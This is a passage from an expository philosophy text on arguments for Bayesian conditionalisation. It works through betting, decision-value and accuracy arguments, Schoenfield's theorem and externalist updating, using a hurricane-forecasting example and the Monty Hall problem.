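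Gallow uses this to argue that the betting argument is invalid. Consider two more participants with the same credences. The first knows she will learn either "green" or "blue", and the second knows she will learn either "cubical" or "spherical". Each faces a partition, so each must plan to conditionalise or be exploitable. Suppose that the right response to evidence depends only on a person's prior and what she learns. Then the original participant should respond to "green" as the first does and to "spherical" as the second does. She should therefore conditionalise in both cases, which we have just seen makes her exploitable.

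So we can't hold both that the right response depends only on the prior and the evidence, and that rational people are never exploitable. Conditionalisation, as philosophers usually understand it, implies the first claim, and the betting argument assumes the second. If cases like this are possible, anyone who accepts the argument's premises must reject conditionalisation as a general rule.

One might reply that the participant would notice whether the light was on. She would then learn "I have learned that it is green", which doesn't overlap with "I have learned that it is spherical". Gallow answers that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is. A later section discusses this possibility.

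If overlapping evidence is possible, we can restrict conditionalisation to cases where the possible evidence forms a partition. The right response to "green" then depends partly on what else one might have learned. Or we can keep the general rule and accept, as Christensen does, that rational people can sometimes be exploited. The restricted rule still covers the forecaster's yes-or-no question, but the restriction makes the betting argument a poor defence of conditionalisation as a rule for all learning.

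### When credences are already incoherent

The standard argument also assumes the person starts with coherent credences. If she doesn't, a bookie can guarantee that she loses money whatever she plans, so the mere existence of a sure loss doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. De Bona and Staffel want to address this case because psychologists have found that people's credences are often incoherent.

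They solve this by comparing the sizes of the losses. They limit the stake on each bet to $1 and find the largest sure loss that a bookie can extract using only the person's present credences, then the largest sure loss when the bookie can also exploit her plan. They call the increase "plan incoherence", and a plan that doesn't increase the loss satisfies "tolerant conditionalisation".

Their example involves two people, Jane and Clara, and is easily adapted to the hurricane. Both give 40% to Panama City, 40% to Pensacola, 90% to Florida and 10% to "not Florida". Their credences for the two towns should add up to their credence for Florida, but they fall 10 points short. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on each town from Jane for 40 cents, sell her a $1 ticket on Florida for 90 cents, and make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The same bets work against Clara.

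Jane plans to give each town 50% if she learns "Florida", while Clara plans to give 30% to Panama City and 70% to Pensacola. Jane's largest sure loss stays at 10 cents, but Clara's rises to 23 cents. The loss would also have stayed at 10 cents with any other planned credence in Panama City from 4/9 to 5/9. Giving the missing 10 points entirely to Pensacola and then conditionalising yields the lower limit, and giving them entirely to Panama City yields the upper one.

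For people with coherent credences, tolerant conditionalisation is the same as the ordinary rule. De Bona and Staffel don't regard it as a strict requirement for people with incoherent credences. If Clara discovers that her 40% for Panama City came from misreading a chart, she should correct the mistake, even if the resulting plan increases her possible loss.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek questions whether the size of a sure loss is the right thing to measure. Konek examines Staffel's earlier use of the idea and argues that credences open to a larger sure loss are often better guides to action. Konek would instead measure how well credences guide decisions in general, using the same kind of scoring rule that other philosophers use to measure accuracy.

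## Arguments from better decisions and greater accuracy

According to Dutch strategy arguments, a plan for updating is flawed if a bookie can exploit it. Other arguments for conditionalisation are based on how well the forecaster can expect a plan to serve her. Some concern the decisions she will make after she gets new evidence, and others concern how close her new credences will be to the truth.

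### Deciding after the news

Suppose the forecaster advises a charity that has one truck of relief supplies. Sending it to the town the storm hit is worth 100, and sending it anywhere else is worth nothing. If she has to choose before the phone call, she picks Panama City, which has an expected value of 60.

Now suppose she can first ask her friend whether the storm hit Florida. If the answer is yes, she conditionalises and sends the truck to Panama City with 75% confidence. If it is no, she sends it to Mobile, also with 75% confidence. Her decision has an expected value of 75 either way, so the call is worth 15 to her.

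In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a free observation never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who conditionalises. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using more evidence. Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

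The proof is easy to follow for the truck. For each option, multiply its value in each possibility by the forecaster's prior credence in that possibility, and add up the results separately for each answer her friend might give:

| Send the truck to | "Florida" | "Not Florida" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama City | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pensacola | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mobile | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Biloxi | 0 | 5 | 5 |

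If she decides now, she has to choose one row, and the best row totals 60. If she waits, she can take the best entry in each column, which gives 60 + 15 = 75. Choosing column by column can't do worse than choosing a row, because she could take every entry from the same row. It does better unless one row is best in every column. If the roads into Alabama and Mississippi were closed, for example, only the top two rows would remain and the call would gain her nothing.

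Conditionalising ensures that she takes the best entry in each column. It scales up every entry in the column for the news she hears by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged, so she chooses the option her prior ranked best for that news. Someone who updates differently may choose an option that her prior ranked lower.

Peter Brown turned this into an argument for conditionalisation in 1976. Whereas Good had compared having evidence with not having it, Brown compared ways of responding to the same evidence. Suppose the charity could also keep the truck at a depot between the two Florida towns, which is worth 72 if the storm hits either of them and nothing otherwise. On learning "Florida", a conditionaliser sends the truck to Panama City, since 75 is more than 72. If the forecaster instead planned to move to 70% and 30%, she would keep it at the depot. By her prior credences,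 that choice is worth 3 less if she learns "Florida", which she thinks is 80% likely, so the plan's expected value is 2.4 lower. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) report the result that conditionalising has the highest expected value whatever the options are, and that for any other plan there are options that would make it strictly worse.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem requires a person's acts to be independent of the facts she is uncertain about, and that its guarantee can fail in games. For example, a card player who peeks at her opponent's hand may end up worse off if the opponent sees her do it and plays differently.

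Good's theorem also requires dynamic consistency, meaning that the choices a person plans before learning something match the ones she makes afterwards. This condition can itself serve as a premise in an argument for conditionalisation. Leonard Savage derived credences from a person's preferences among options, and *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) reports that within that tradition conditionalisation is the only dynamically consistent way to update. The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that earlier plans bind later choices.

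### Scoring credences for accuracy

People also have opinions they will never act on, and it seems possible to do better or worse with those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes an approach that uses the methods of decision theory to evaluate credences. The options are the credences a person might adopt, and their value is purely epistemic. In the most common version, only accuracy counts.

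The inaccuracy of a set of credences is its distance from the truth, as measured by a scoring rule. The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It gives a credence of x in a proposition a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, and adds up the penalties for all the propositions.

Predd and colleagues, in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), work through the case of someone who is 60% confident in a proposition. She expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she announced 65% instead, she would expect 0.2425. In general, someone with a credence of p expects the number x to earn

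p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

This is smallest when x = p, so she expects her own credence to do better than any other number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the probability rules expects her own set of credences to be less inaccurate than any other set. Pettigrew and Briggs call such credences "smug".

Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty for a credence of x were its distance from the truth, 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. Someone with a credence of 60% would then expect a penalty of 0.48 from keeping it and 0.40 from becoming certain. She would have a reason to become certain without learning anything, which seems absurd.

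### The most accurate plan, by the prior's lights

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, thought that existing defences of conditionalisation had missed the obvious question of whether following it can reasonably be expected to have good epistemic results. They proved that conditionalising has higher expected epistemic value than any other plan. When epistemic value is measured by accuracy, the proof needs only a strictly proper score and a partition of possible evidence. I(q, w) denotes the inaccuracy of credences q in possibility w.

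1. Each possibility belongs to exactly one cell E of the partition. If that possibility is actual, the forecaster learns E and adopts the credences that her plan prescribes for E, written q_E.
2. Cell E therefore contributes c(E) × Σ c(w | E) × I(q_E, w) to the expected inaccuracy of the plan, where the sum covers the possibilities in E.
3. That sum is the inaccuracy that someone with her prior credences conditional on E, c(· | E), would expect q_E to have.
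4. Those conditional credences obey the probability rules, so by strict propriety the sum is smallest when q_E is c(· | E) itself.
5. She can choose q_E separately for each cell, so the best plan is to conditionalise in every cell that has positive credence.

The reasoning is almost the same as for the truck. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, presents the two proofs one after the other. The main change is that the accuracy of a set of credences replaces the value of an action. Step 1 fails without a partition, and the next section discusses Schoenfield's theorem about such cases.

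In the hurricane case, conditionalising gives 75% to the likelier town in whichever cell the forecaster learns and 25% to the other. Compare a plan that gives them 70% and 30%. If the storm hit Panama City, the first plan leaves her credences in Panama City and Pensacola off by 0.25 each, so her score is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. The other figures come about in the same way:

| Plan | Storm hit Panama City or Mobile | Storm hit Pensacola or Biloxi | Expected inaccuracy |
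|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.380 |

Her prior gives 75% to the first column of scores and 25% to the second. (The table scores only her credences in the four towns. Scoring all sixteen propositions would multiply every figure by four.)

The 70/30 plan does worse in expectation, but it would leave her more accurate if the storm hit Pensacola or Biloxi. Pettigrew and Briggs think this limits what the argument can prove. Buying a lottery ticket may be foolish, but it isn't inconsistent, because the ticket might win. They also ask why the plan should be judged by her prior. Some decision theorists reject the principle of maximising expected value, because they think a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

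### Doing better wherever the storm lands

Pettigrew and Briggs avoid these worries by scoring the prior and the plan as a pair. The pair's inaccuracy is the inaccuracy of the prior plus that of the credences the plan would produce. They prove that if the plan does not conditionalise on the prior, some other pair is more accurate in every possibility and so dominates the original.

If the forecaster keeps her usual prior and the 70/30 plan, one prior and plan that together dominate hers start from slightly different credences (58% for Panama City, 22.4% for Pensacola, 13.9% for Mobile and 5.7% for Biloxi) and conditionalise on them. After learning "Florida", she would then have credences of about 72% in Panama City and 28% in Pensacola. After learning "not Florida", she would have about 71% in Mobile and 29% in Biloxi.

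| Total inaccuracy | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her prior, with the 70/30 plan | 0.405 | 2.005 | 1.305 | 2.305 |
| The new prior, conditionalising | 0.404 | 2.002 | 1.300 | 2.301 |

The gains are tiny, but she can be sure of them without giving any town a probability. If she kept her prior and only switched to conditionalising, she would not have this guarantee, because her total would rise to 2.150 if the storm hit Pensacola.

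The proof is geometrical. The prior and all the planned posteriors are written as one row of numbers. Each town then gets its own row, in which the truth (1 for that town and 0 for the rest) replaces the prior and the posterior she would have there, while the posterior for the other answer stays the same. With the Brier score, the squared distance between the original row and a town's row is the total inaccuracy of the prior and plan if the storm hit that town. Pettigrew and Briggs show that the prior is probabilistic and the plan conditionalises on it exactly when the original row is a weighted average of the towns' rows. If it isn't, it lies outside the shape that those rows enclose, and some point inside the shape is closer to every town's row.

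The result concerns how well the prior and plan fit together. It doesn't settle which of them the forecaster should change, and she has no special reason to adopt the pair in the table. Philosophers call this kind of requirement "wide scope". Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to plan to conditionalise on whatever prior she has. This is closer to what the expected-accuracy argument supports.

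Dominance also needs more assumptions about the score. The score must be strictly proper, and it must be a sum of separate penalties, one for each credence. Each penalty must depend only on the credence and on whether the proposition is true, and must vary continuously with the credence. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) has since extended the corresponding theorem for probabilism to scores that are not sums.

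The assumption that the prior's inaccuracy can be added to the posterior's is easier to question. Pettigrew and Briggs allow the two to have different weights, for someone who cares less about her future accuracy, but greater accuracy in one must still be able to make up for less in the other. In the table, if the storm hit Panama City, the new prior is less accurate than the forecaster's own, with an inaccuracy of 0.249 against 0.225. The new pair has a lower total inaccuracy only because its posterior is more accurate.

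Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in the original theorem, which stated that no conditionalising pair is even weakly dominated. (One pair weakly dominates another if it is never less accurate and is sometimes more so.) A forecaster might have zero credence that the storm will hit Biloxi, and plan to become certain of Pensacola if she hears that it hit Biloxi. She still counts as conditionalising, because the rule doesn't cover evidence with zero credence. But planning to become certain of Biloxi instead would make her more accurate if the storm hit Biloxi and no less accurate otherwise. The error matters because Pettigrew and Briggs count a pair as irrational only if it is dominated by something that is not itself weakly dominated. Nielsen repairs the argument by adding that a plan must always make a person certain of what she learns. Every pair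 that fails to conditionalise is then dominated by one that conditionalises, meets this condition, and is not itself weakly dominated.

### Plans that permit more than one response

So far, each plan has specified exactly one set of credences for each piece of evidence. In *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew calls this assumption deterministic updating and shows how much depends on it. He finds it hard to motivate, especially for subjective Bayesians. Since they permit a huge range of priors, it is unclear why they should permit only one response to the evidence once someone has picked a prior.

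Consider a rule that lets the forecaster move to either 70/30 or 80/20, whichever answer her friend gives. It doesn't even permit 75/25, the response that conditionalisation requires. Yet no Dutch strategy works against it, because her prior is a weighted average of the four posteriors it permits. If the 70/30 and 80/20 responses to "Florida" each have a weight of 0.4, and the two responses to "not Florida" each have a weight of 0.1, the average for Panama City is

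0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% = 60%,

and the other three towns also come out right.

Pettigrew calls such a rule super-conditionalising. We can extend the forecaster's prior to cover how she will respond, and then treat each posterior as the result of conditionalising on both the news and her response to it. For "Florida", the extended credences would be:

| | Panama City | Pensacola |
|---|---|---|
| She moves to 70/30 | 28% | 12% |
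| She moves to 80/20 | 32% | 8% |

Panama City has 28 of the 40 points, or 70%, in the top row and 32 of 40, or 80%, in the bottom row. Nearly any response that makes her certain of what she learned could belong to some rule of this kind. The betting argument therefore places very little restriction on what she actually does, unless we assume deterministic updating.

Whether the other arguments exclude the rule depends on how we score it. We could average the scores of the responses it permits. If the storm hit Panama City, the two responses score 0.18 and 0.08, which average 0.13. If it hit Pensacola, they score 0.98 and 1.28, which average 1.13. Conditionalising scores 0.125 and 1.125, so it does better in both cases, and it also does better if the storm hit Mobile or Biloxi. Scored this way, the rule fails the tests of both expected accuracy and dominance. It also fails Brown's test, since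 she would sometimes leave the truck at the depot when her prior favours sending it to Panama City.

The alternative is to treat her response as another fact about the world and score each combination of town and response separately. The rule then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.370 by the extended credences in the table, lower than the 0.375 she would get by conditionalising on the news alone. None of the arguments excludes the rule under this scoring. The dominance argument becomes the weakest, since it fails to exclude even some rules that a bookie could exploit.

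Pettigrew thinks both methods are reasonable and sees no argument that rules out the second. But the second method favours the rule only if the forecaster treats her own response as evidence about where the storm hit. In the table, she is 53% likely to move to 80/20 if the storm hit Panama City, but only 40% likely if it hit Pensacola. If she chose between the two responses by tossing a coin, her choice would carry no information about the storm, and the rule's expected inaccuracy would be 0.380. Pettigrew's test for permissibility requires only that some extension of the forecaster's prior would favour the rule. It seems fairer to ask whether she has any reason to accept that extension.

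### From making the plan to carrying it out

A further premise is needed to show that someone who plans to conditionalise should actually do so. One such premise, discussed by the philosopher Sarah Paul, is diachronic continence, the principle that it is irrational to make a plan and then not follow it, at least if nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, doubts that this is a requirement on belief. Dropping plans may waste time and effort, but that is a practical problem with no clear connection to accuracy.

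The step is shorter if the argument appeals to dispositions instead of plans. If the forecaster is disposed to respond to "Florida" in exactly one way, a bad update shows that the disposition is bad. Rooyakkers replies that few people have such exact dispositions.

Another approach is to repeat the expected-accuracy argument after the call. But she would then have to judge her new credences by her old ones, which still give Florida only 80%. Pettigrew has objected that she knows those credences are defective, since otherwise she wouldn't need to replace them. And even if she does use them, conditionalising may not come out best. Suppose she considers only posteriors that give Florida 100%, and picks the one with the best expected Brier score by her old credences. She will choose 70% for Panama City and 30% for Pensacola. This differs from the 75/25 she would get by conditionalising because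 she is still counting how inaccurate she would be if the storm had hit Mobile or Biloxi, which she now knows it didn't.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew left those possibilities out of the sum, which brings back 75/25. Gallow objected that the truncated sum is no longer an expected value, so the usual reasons for maximising expected value don't apply to it. He suggested that learning "Florida" changes what it is reasonable for her to care about. She should now be indifferent to how accurate she would have been had the storm missed Florida, and so count every posterior as equally good in those cases. The ordinary expected value then favours conditionalising.

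Rooyakkers combines Gallow's idea with dominance. Rooyakkers adds the inaccuracy of the forecaster's earlier credences to that of her later ones, but the later ones affect the total only in possibilities where her evidence is true. If her later credences don't come from conditionalising the earlier ones, some other pair of earlier and later credences has a lower total in every possibility. This argument doesn't need a plan or a partition, and it doesn't require her to trust her old credences.

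The argument still applies to her earlier and later credences as a pair, and by the time she hears the news, she can choose only the later ones. Pettigrew and Briggs describe someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes her mind, and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. She would have more money if she had never bought them, so her two choices together are dominated. But each seemed best to her when she made it, and it wasn't irrational to change her mind. They take the same view of a forecaster who changes her mind about her prior. Her earlier and later credences don't fit together, but she need not conditionalise on a prior she has given up. A sceptic could go further and deny that accuracy summed over time matters at all, as long as a person's credences are rational at each moment. Pettigrew and Briggs say they aren't sure how to settle that dispute.

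## When it is unclear what was learned

When the things a person might learn overlap, two accurate descriptions of the same news can lead to different credences, so she has to decide which description to conditionalise on.

### The Monty Hall problem

The best-known case comes from a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You think the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and you pick door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to show you a goat. This time he opens door 3. Should you stay with door 1 or switch to door 2?

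If you conditionalise on "door 3 hides a goat", your credences in doors 1 and 2 each rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and you have no reason to switch. But you also know that the host opened door 3 when he might have opened door 2. Suppose he tosses a coin if both of the other doors hide goats. Your credences before he moves are then:

| Car is behind | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
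| Door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Conditionalising on "the host opened door 3" keeps only the last column, which adds up to 1/2. Your credence in door 1 is therefore (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 and your credence in door 2 is 2/3, so you should switch. Door 2 is more likely because the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car is behind door 1.

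The second answer is right, because you saw which door he opened and should conditionalise on everything you learn. "He opened door 2" and "he opened door 3" form a partition, but "door 2 hides a goat" and "door 3 hides a goat" don't, because both are true if you picked the car.

The exact figure depends on the host's habits. If q is your credence that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, your credence in door 1 after he opens door 3 should be q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 when q is 1/2. Its maximum is 1/2, which it reaches only when q is 1, meaning you are certain that he opens door 3 whenever he can. Switching therefore never makes you less likely to win.

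Grünwald and Halpern discuss a version with prisoners in *Updating Probabilities*. The authorities will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If he conditionalises on "b will die" or on "c will die", his credence that he will die falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Either answer would lower his credence to 1/2, so he could have lowered it without asking, which can't be right.

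### When the simpler description is safe

In both puzzles, the right answer comes from using a larger set of possibilities, which covers where the car is or who will die and also what the host or jailer would do in each case. Grünwald and Halpern call this larger set the sophisticated space. They call the smaller set, which leaves out what the host or jailer would do, the naive space.

People would often prefer to work in the naive space. To use the other space, the forecaster would need credences about every remark her friend might make, given each place the storm might land. She may not think about what her friend might say until she has heard the remark.

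Statisticians have a condition, called coarsening at random, for when the naive space gives the right answer. Suppose that a person hears only true messages. The condition is that, for each message E, she is equally likely to hear it in every possibility in which it is true. If w and v are two such possibilities, and she gives each some positive credence, then

c(hear E | w) = c(hear E | v).

This works because her credence in w after hearing E is proportional to c(w) × c(hear E | w). If c(hear E | w) is the same for every possibility w in E, hearing E preserves the ratios between her credences in those possibilities, as conditionalising on E does.

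The game-show host can't satisfy the condition for both of his possible moves. He has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the condition would require him always to open door 3 if the car is behind door 1. By the same reasoning, it would also require him always to open door 2 if the car is behind door 1. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition can't hold for both messages when there are only two possible messages and they overlap, unless the person's credence that both are true is 0 or 1. The condition is certain to hold regardless of the messenger's habits only when the possible messages never overlap.

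With more than two messages, overlap can be harmless. Suppose the host picks one of the two goats at random and opens its door, even if it is the door you chose. If he opens door 3, your credence that the car is behind door 1 should be 1/2, because he was equally likely to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. Conditionalising on "door 3 hides a goat" gives the same answer. Overlap is also harmless if someone chooses which question to ask without regard to the answer, and then reports the answer truthfully.

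Much of the statistical work on the condition concerns missing data. In a simple case, a researcher gets either a patient's complete record or nothing. She can treat a missing record as uninformative about the patient only if the record's contents don't affect how likely it is to go missing.

The forecaster's friend might fail the condition without meaning to mislead her. Suppose the friend says "somewhere east of Biloxi". This rules out only Biloxi, so conditionalising on it raises the forecaster's credence in Mobile from 15% to about 16%. But someone who knew that the storm had hit Florida might well have said so. If the friend would have said "Florida" half the time when it was true, and "somewhere east of Biloxi" the rest of the time, the forecaster's credence in Mobile should be about 27%. If the friend would always have said "Florida" when it was true, the forecaster should be certain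 of Mobile.

She may have no idea which of these is right. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for such cases, where conditionalising in the naive space gives the wrong answer and the sophisticated space is hard to specify.

### Schoenfield's theorem

Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalising has the highest expected accuracy requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) asks what happens without this assumption. Schoenfield imagines that the world has a bucket of propositions and throws one of them at you. These propositions need not form a partition. The bucket could contain both "Florida" and "Pensacola", even though the second entails the first.

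For each proposition E that you might learn, let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing you learn. Exactly one proposition of this form is true, so together they form a partition even if the Es overlap. We can therefore replace E with L(E) in Greaves and Wallace's proof. The result is Schoenfield's theorem that the plan with the greatest expected accuracy is to respond to learning E by conditionalising on L(E), not on E.

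The Monty Hall problem is a small example. Suppose you score your credences in the three doors by the Brier score. If you conditionalise on "door 3 hides a goat", you give the other two doors 1/2 each, and your penalty is 0.5 wherever the car is. If you instead conditionalise on having learned that door 3 hides a goat, and the host tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, you give 1/3 to your door and 2/3 to the other one. Your penalty is then about 0.22 if the car is behind the other door and 0.89 if it is behind yours. The car is twice as likely to be behind the other door, so your expected penalty is about 0.44.

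Philosophers call a piece of evidence E transparent if you are certain in advance that you will learn E if and only if E is true. Conditionalising on E then gives the same result as conditionalising on L(E), the proposition that you learn E. The results can differ when E is not transparent. Schoenfield shows that all your possible evidence is transparent if and only if it forms a partition and you are certain that anything you learn will be true.

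Surprisingly, the theorem implies that if rational updating means maximising expected accuracy, a person who learns something must also be certain that she has learned it. Schoenfield argues only for this conditional claim and doesn't defend that view of rational updating.

Other arguments for conditionalisation offer little help. Schultheis (2025) notes in *Accurate Updating* that not all of them appeal to expected accuracy, and that Pettigrew and Briggs argue from dominance instead. But Zendejas Medina (2023) points out in *Just as Planned* that their argument also assumes the evidence is true and forms a partition. Matthias Hild reached a similar result about bets in 1998, showing that if evidence isn't transparent, the only plan safe from a Dutch strategy is the one in Schoenfield's theorem.

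### A red wall and a red light

Externalists about evidence deny that people can always tell what they have learned.

Suppose a woman sees a wall that looks red. In the good case, the wall is red and the lighting is normal. In the bad case, the wall is white and lit by a red lamp. She can't tell the two cases apart by looking. Before she looked, she was certain that the wall would look red, and her credence was 90% in the good case and 10% in the bad case.

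According to externalists such as Timothy Williamson, she has different evidence in the two cases. In the good case, her evidence includes the fact that the wall is red, because she sees that it is. In the bad case, she learns only that it looks red. The wall looks red in the good case too, so she can't tell from this which case she is in. Her evidence in the bad case is therefore not transparent, because she can't tell from it what her evidence is.

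Internalists reply that her evidence is the same in both cases, namely that the wall looks red. But this reply invites scepticism, as Gallow (2018) remarks in *Updating for Externalists*. If all our evidence is about how things look, it is hard to see how we could know anything about the walls themselves.

If externalists are right about her evidence, the two rules give her the following credences that the wall is red:

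| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| What she learns | The wall is red | The wall looks red |
| Conditionalising on what she learned | 100% | 90% |
| Conditionalising on having learned it | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row is perfectly accurate but hard to take seriously as advice, because in the bad case she would have to become certain that the wall only looks red because of a red lamp, even though everything looks just as it would if the wall were red.

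The same problem arises in Williamson's example of an unmarked clock. Someone glances at a clock face with one hand and no numbers. If the hand is at 3 minutes past, she learns that it is somewhere from 2 to 4, and if it is at 2 minutes past, she learns that it is somewhere from 1 to 3. Each position gives her different evidence, so if she conditionalises on having that evidence, she will be certain of the exact position. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, agrees that this would be the most accurate result, but thinks it natural to say that she couldn't reliably achieve it.

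Ordinary conditionalising has a different fault. The woman expects to become more confident that the wall is red simply by looking at it. Before she looks, she is 90% confident that it is red, but she can work out that her average credence after looking will be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 90% = 99%.

The philosopher Bernhard Salow showed how this could be used for self-deception, in an example that Gallow retells. You want to believe that you are popular, but your credence is only 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under one of three cups. The friend puts it under the middle cup if you are popular, and otherwise under one of the outer cups, chosen by coin toss. The friend then lifts an empty outer cup. If you learn only that this cup is empty, and conditionalise on that, your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2, whichever cup it was. Repeating the game raises it to 2/3,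 then 4/5, then 8/9.

This is the Monty Hall mistake again, and someone who notices which cup the friend lifted can avoid it. But an externalist who allows that a person might fail to learn what her evidence is can't assume she will notice. Salow concludes that externalism is false. Gallow concludes only that externalists should give up conditionalisation.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow offers externalists a replacement. He imagines a person in a room with a screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Pressing a button resets her credences. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses the button next to the matching one without realising. The screen represents her experience, and the buttons represent her ways of responding to it.

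It would be unwise to set button 2 so that it makes her certain that the screen showed 2. She should allow for having pressed it by accident. Write T_f for the proposition that experience has taught her f and nothing more, and U_e for the proposition that she has responded as though it taught her e. Gallow's rule for her new credence in X is

c_e(X) = Σ c(X | T_f) × c(T_f | U_e),

where the sum covers everything that experience might have taught her. She treats her own response rather like the reading of an instrument with a known error rate.

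Suppose the screen shows her a clock hand that is equally likely to be at any of four positions around the dial, numbered 1 to 4 in order. She responds correctly 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of being off by one position in each direction. If she responds as though the hand is at 2, she should have 80% credence in position 2 and 10% each in positions 1 and 3, ruling out only position 4. She should also be only 66% confident that her response was the one for position 2, because she can't directly observe how she responded.

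Gallow proves that this rule has the greatest expected accuracy among the plans available to someone with those error rates, if the score meets conditions like those in Pettigrew and Briggs's dominance argument. If the person is certain she won't make a mistake, the rule gives the same result as Schoenfield's. It also prevents the trick with the cups, because her present credence always equals the average of the credences she expects to have.

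Isaacs and Russell (2023), in *Updating without evidence*, take a similar approach. They point out that people don't reliably carry out plans for what to believe. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth, for example, will probably end up certain of some falsehoods. We should therefore judge a plan by the credences a person would actually have if she tried to follow it. When her beliefs track certain facts perfectly, those facts can play the usual role of evidence, but she can still look for the most accurate plan when they don't.

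Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, explains an example that Isaacs and Russell take from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose your friend and a stranger are equally likely to walk in. You will certainly recognise your friend if she arrives, but you would mistake the stranger for her half the time. The best plan is to be 2/3 confident that it is your friend if you seem to recognise her, and certain that it is a stranger if you don't.

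Isaacs and Russell argue that if someone can only manage credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 in some proposition, her best plan depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose her evidence supports the proposition to degree 0.8. By the Brier score, a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.20 and a credence of 0.5 has one of 0.25, so 1 is better. The logarithmic score, which is also common, gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so by that score 0.5 is better.

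Schwarz doubts that this person is doing as well as rationality requires. We can ask which of her three options is best, but the credence she ought to have is 0.8. Poor eyesight is different, because an ideally rational person could have it. He also thinks Isaacs and Russell prove their results only by restricting the available plans too much. In their models, a person guesses which possibility is actual and then applies a rule to the guess, but someone who conditionalises doesn't seem to be guessing anything.

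In his other piece, Schwarz argues that cases like the red wall usually involve some failure of rationality anyway. The woman presumably has the same beliefs in the good and bad cases. If her evidence differs between them, her beliefs must fail to match it in at least one. So an ideally rational person who knew she was could never be in such a situation. Schwarz admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because the woman might match her beliefs to her evidence in both cases but be unable to tell what she believes.

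### Keeping the ordinary rule

Zendejas Medina defends conditionalising on E itself, even when E isn't transparent. The defence depends on which plans a rational person has to carry out. For example, a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. She does, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their betting suggests that she is losing. She isn't irrational if she doesn't raise, because she hasn't learned that she has the best hand.

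The woman in front of the white wall is in the same position. Her best plan for the situation "I have learned only that the wall looks red" is to become certain that the wall is white. But she hasn't learned that she is in that situation, so she needn't carry out that plan. She has learned that the wall looks red, and her best plan for the situation "the wall looks red" is to conditionalise on the wall's looking red.

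To prove this, Zendejas Medina compares plans for E only in the possibilities where E is true. A plan's expected accuracy there depends on the agent's prior credences conditional on E, and strict propriety implies that adopting those same credences maximizes it.

The other premise is that she should stick to the plan if she learns exactly the condition it was made for. Someone who plans to wear a raincoat if it rains might wake up to rain and take an umbrella instead. She may have learned something else that justifies the change, such as that the raincoat has a hole. But the rain alone can't be her reason for changing her mind about what to do if it rains.

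Zendejas Medina adds that conditionalising on E fits better with the idea that people should believe what their evidence supports. The fact that someone has learned that it is raining obviously supports the claim that they have evidence about the weather, but the fact that it is raining does not strongly support the claim that anyone has such evidence.

The argument has to evaluate the plan for each piece of evidence separately, because plans for overlapping conditions don't combine into one complete plan. But this leaves the problem of bias unsolved. Although each of the woman's plans is best for its own condition, she still expects them, on average, to make her more confident that the wall is red. If that is irrational, as Gallow thinks, evaluating her plans one at a time isn't enough.

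Zendejas Medina thinks Gallow's rule belongs to a less idealised standard of rationality, one that allows for human error. They still disagree about people who know they won't make mistakes. Gallow thinks such people can't be uncertain what their evidence is, but Zendejas Medina thinks they can, simply because their evidence may not settle the question.

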